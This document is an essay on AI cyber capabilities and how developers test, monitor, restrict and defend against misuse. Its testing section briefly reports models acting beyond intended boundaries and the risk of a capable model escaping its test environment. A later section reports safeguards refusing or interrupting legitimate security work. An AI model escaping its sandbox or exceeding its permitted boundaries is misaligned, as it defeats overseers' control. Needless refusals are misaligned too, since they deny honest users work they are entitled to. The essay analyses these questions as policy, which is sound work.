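In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected the time horizon on METR's software tasks,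 at an 80% success rate, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April.

Todd also predicted slower progress than occurred on several measures. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so those figures were too low. Planning for six months when the answer might be four would be the same mistake.

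Both analyses support the premise that ability rises quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that harm rises at the same rate. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Epoch AI found that its respondents had a mixed record in predicting real-world effects. A forecaster could have greatly underestimated scores on Cybench and still have been right to expect no surge in serious British incidents up to August 2026.

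### Five things that "staying ahead" can mean

Companies use phrases such as "staying ahead" for at least five activities, and the argument supports some of them much better than others.

| Activity | Helps against open-weight models? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Yes | Money, and accidents during tests |
| Watching users | No | Privacy |
| Restricting access | Only until they catch up | Delay and refusals for honest users |
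| Arming defenders | Yes | Money, and staff to make repairs |
| Warning the public | Yes | Lost trust if the warning is wrong |

The argument is strongest for testing, because an attempt at one of AISI's tasks costs about $10 and without test results nobody can tell when the other measures are needed. The main risk is that a capable model gets out of its test environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found cases of its models acting beyond the intended boundaries, in addition to the more serious Hugging Face attack in its own tests. These accidents are a reason to isolate tests better rather than to stop testing, since a developer that stopped would still have the model but would know less about it.

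Developers also have good reasons to monitor users early. People can misuse weak models, and investigators need to know what normal use looks like before they can spot a change. But monitoring can range from counting suspicious commands to having staff read conversations, which is far more intrusive, and these reasons do not show how much intrusion is justified.

Restricting access early is harder to defend. If OpenAI had limited GPT-4 to vetted customers in 2024, it would have inconvenienced millions of people to withhold a model that gave most attackers little help. The lead-time example supports building identity checks and other access controls in advance, and using them only when test results come close to the dangerous level. OpenAI did roughly this when it announced plans for a trusted access programme in December 2025, two months before it first treated a model as High.

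Giving defenders better tools is worthwhile even if the forecasts are wrong, since repairing a flaw also stops attackers who don't use AI. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter in favour of this (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). In the letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories ask organisations to treat their worst weaknesses as urgently as an incident. They suggest using cheaper models for most of the work and the strongest models for the hardest problems. They also ask governments to pay for defences at essential services that cannot afford their own. Many of the signatories sell the tools they recommend, which is a reason to examine the spending but does not make the advice bad.

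A public warning takes little effort to give, but it is easy to ignore, particularly if earlier warnings did not come true. The open letter predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. By December, the attacks had clearly become more widespread, but British and American agencies did not find that the methods had become more sophisticated.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

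The same model can help one person repair a flaw and another exploit it, so early access helps defenders only if they can act on what they learn. Official opinion is divided on who benefits more, sometimes within one agency. The NCSC has warned that the best models could shift the balance towards attackers, according to Futurescot. It has also described them as a chance for defenders to get ahead, and one speaker reported that the British government was finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to uncover (Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*).

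These statements are compatible if the answer changes over time. The heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI would help defence "over time" but was also making threats faster, larger and more sophisticated.

Software patches show why defenders may do badly at first. When a company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. Suppose this takes them 30 days and an organisation installs patches within 21, leaving it nine days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the organisation is exposed for 19 days. If AI also halves the installation time, it is still exposed for 8.5 days. If both sides had become ten times faster, the organisation would have stayed safe, so its safety depends on which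 side speeds up more.

The NCSC's Dave Chismon expects attackers to speed up more than defenders, because organisational politics is the main thing holding defenders back. For example, setting up a team to monitor an organisation's systems means agreeing legal terms and policies before any data can move, ITPro reported. Chismon called it an "inconvenient truth" that automated defence might struggle to keep up.

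Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks this underrates the attackers' problems. He told Global Security Mag that an attacker cannot let an agent act unsupervised, because it might hit the wrong target or leave evidence that leads to an arrest, whereas an engineer whose agent breaks the company's network faces at worst a lawsuit. Krell is right that attackers take risks too, but the threat of arrest does little to deter hackers who work for a government or live in a country that will not extradite them. More usefully, he suggests that organisations could approve certain low-risk, reversible actions in advance, so that nobody has to authorise each one during an attack.

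Defenders have a better chance in the long run. They can search their own code before they release it, and once they fix a flaw and customers install the fix, attackers can no longer use it. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security Technology told Global Security Mag that her company had combined a testing tool with a coding agent and cut critical flaws in one demonstration from ten to zero in four runs. This was a vendor's own demonstration, and repairs are much slower when they depend on volunteers, as the thousands of unrepaired flaws from Project Glasswing show. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security gave another reason for doubt: organisations keep adding new services, and each one gives attackers something else to examine.

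If attackers and defenders end up with equally good tools, AI may matter less to who wins. RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects the advantage to move to areas where human skill or access still matters, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and the help of insiders.

### "Fear-based marketing"

Companies that sell AI gain when people believe it is powerful, and they also judge how dangerous their own products are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" when it restricted Mythos Preview. About a month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted security teams, according to The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026).

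Two opinion columns in The Indian Express put the complaint more carefully. *Mythos shows that in age of AI, no system is safe* argued that Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it created the threat and also chose who would get the remedy. *How India should prepare for the Mythos era* observed that Anthropic raised the alarm and then sold protection, while winning praise for its restraint. The second column also cited an analysis by the software company Red Hat, which would have classed many of the flaws as low risk in its own products. Both writers still accepted that the model's abilities were real.

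Developers may have a motive to exaggerate what their models can do, which is a reason to look for outside evidence. There is now plenty of outside evidence about capability, including AISI's tests. Developers also have a motive to play down what their models can do, because a company that wants to release a model quickly would rather find that it is below a threshold. Many of the forecasters whose Cybench predictions were too low had expected developers to play down their models' abilities. Anyone who distrusts developers' warnings should therefore distrust their reassurances too.

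The objection that developers grade themselves is harder to answer, especially for safeguards, which outsiders can rarely examine in full. Aguirre and colleagues recommended that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models provide. They also proposed a widely accessible database linking the misuse that developers see with the attacks that investigators see. Outsiders could then check whether banned accounts had led to real break-ins.

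### The cost to honest users

OpenAI monitors for signs of hacking in every product that uses its most advanced models, and both software and people may review what it flags. Almost all of the users it monitors are doing nothing wrong. The privacy objection is that these users lose some confidentiality so that OpenAI can catch a very small number of attackers.

Suppose 100 of a service's million users are attackers, and its monitoring system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users, so about 92% of the people whose activity a reviewer might read are innocent. Many of these innocent users will be security professionals, because their work looks most like an attack.

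A developer can make monitoring less intrusive by requiring several separate warning signs before a person reads anything, and by deleting records that reveal no misuse. But less intrusive monitoring also catches less misuse. A system that looked at one conversation at a time would probably have missed the Russian-speaking malware programmer who kept changing accounts. OpenAI has since let its systems consider more information when they monitor high-risk users. Concentrating on accounts that already look suspicious is a reasonable compromise, provided someone outside the company can check how it chooses them.

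Monitoring can also stop legitimate work. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, told SecurityBrief UK that fewer unnecessary refusals let authorised researchers keep their momentum and spend more time checking what they find. The work that refusals delay can be significant. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved defenders, helped find two unknown flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, which Google then fixed.

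The companies respond by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for them. This approach works for a large bank with a security department, but less well for a student, an independent researcher or the one person who looks after a small charity's computers. The first Indian Express column called Project Glasswing a "deeply unequal" partnership that left old and poorly funded systems almost untouched. Restrictions therefore do the most harm when developers grant exceptions slowly or only to organisations they already know. They are easiest to justify for requests that help attackers much more than defenders, such as those for ransomware, and hardest to justify for ordinary searches for flaws.

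### Models that nobody can watch

Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET argued in *Beyond the hype* that people could achieve results similar to Mythos Preview's with models already available, including open ones. If he is right, monitoring Claude or ChatGPT mainly inconveniences honest customers while attackers use other models. The FBI found that most of the ARTEX copies it examined used Chinese models, which supports his argument. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that users can cheaply remove some models' safeguards, and that thieves could steal a poorly protected closed model.

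Janosik's claim was too strong for exploit writing, at which Mythos Preview did far better than other models in the spring of 2026. Restricting the best models does keep some capabilities from attackers, but only for a while. Open-weight models lag closed ones by about six months, so a developer that restricts a new model gives defenders about six months to prepare. If they need a year, they have to start about six months before the model exists.

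This objection shows that monitoring accounts is not enough on its own, but it hardly weakens the case for testing. Tests of the best closed models show roughly what the models anyone can download will be able to do some months later, which is useful to defenders even if nobody can monitor the people who download them. A developer that plans to publish a model's files has the strongest reason to test the model first, because it can't withdraw the files afterward.

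### Warning about a capability while building it

A company that expects a dangerous ability could also decide not to create it. Critics can find some support in Anthropic's March 2025 report, where the company wrote that planning its tests and thresholds in advance helped it to "move faster, not slower". If monitoring makes developers comfortable with going faster, the danger they are monitoring for will arrive sooner.

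More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the frontier*, which calls for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. The signatories are not asking for development to end, but their statement assumes that people can choose its speed, which the lead-time calculation takes as given. In the example above, a slowdown that lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight would give defenders another 16 months, which is more than most safeguards programmes could save by working faster.

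The companies usually reply that someone else would build the capability anyway. The August open letter says that cyber capabilities are advancing worldwide and that no single company should control the future. This is a fair objection to a company acting alone, since its competitors were only months behind, but a poor argument against an agreement that covers all of them. Such an agreement would need the kind of tools that the employees want to develop.

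The case for early monitoring does not settle this dispute, because it is only a reason to watch for a capability that may be coming, not a reason to create one. People who want to slow development also need monitoring, since nobody can enforce a limit on a capability without measuring it.

### Basic security and resilience

Many security specialists would rather spend the money on ordinary protection. When OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its next models might reach High, ThreatAware chief executive Jon Abbott said this showed the need to focus on the basics, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, calls effective security controls the best defence against AI-made exploits. Janosik expects many of the most damaging attacks to use old flaws and careless settings,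 and the autumn attacks have so far matched his prediction.

An ordinary company should fix basic security problems, such as default passwords, before it worries about AI. But OpenAI cannot change its customers' passwords. It can test its models and ban attackers, and the money it spends on monitoring would not otherwise go to fixing a customer's network. Monitoring and basic security compete more directly for money in a government's budget. Basic security also leaves some systems exposed, because even a fully updated system contains flaws that nobody has found. GPT-6 Astra used such flaws to break into a hardened browser.

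Idaho National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, goes further and doubts that defenders can keep winning in the digital world at all. It compares the contest to a treadmill that AI has sped up. One alternative to keeping pace is to limit the damage from a successful attack. For example, a mechanical pressure-relief valve will protect a pipe whatever an intruder does to the software.

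That is close to the view of those who put society's resilience first. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of the response to AI and want to make it central. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that still works when attackers have them. In *Resilience for a Digital Age*, Citron and Eichensehr (2025) point out that resilience helps more or less regardless of where a threat comes from, and that it relies on actions a country controls. For example, a hospital that can work from paper records for a week is better prepared for an attack by an AI agent or a traditional ransomware gang, and for a failed software update.

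These writers have even more reason than the developers to want early warning. If safeguards on a model take 12 months to build but preparing a country's hospitals takes 36, the lead-time formula puts the latest start for the hospitals two years earlier. They disagree with the developers mainly about what to measure and what to do with the result. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) noted that many existing approaches concentrate on finding dangerous capabilities and changing how developers build and release models. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose testing the models and also measuring a society's vulnerability and its capacity to cope and adapt. A test score of 80% might mean little danger in a country that installs software patches within hours but great danger in one that takes months.

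Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the models' capabilities will. This is less reassuring for hacking, because attackers can change faster than defenders. Attackers were using ARTEX within about a month of its release, whereas a public body may take longer than that to choose a replacement for an old computer system.
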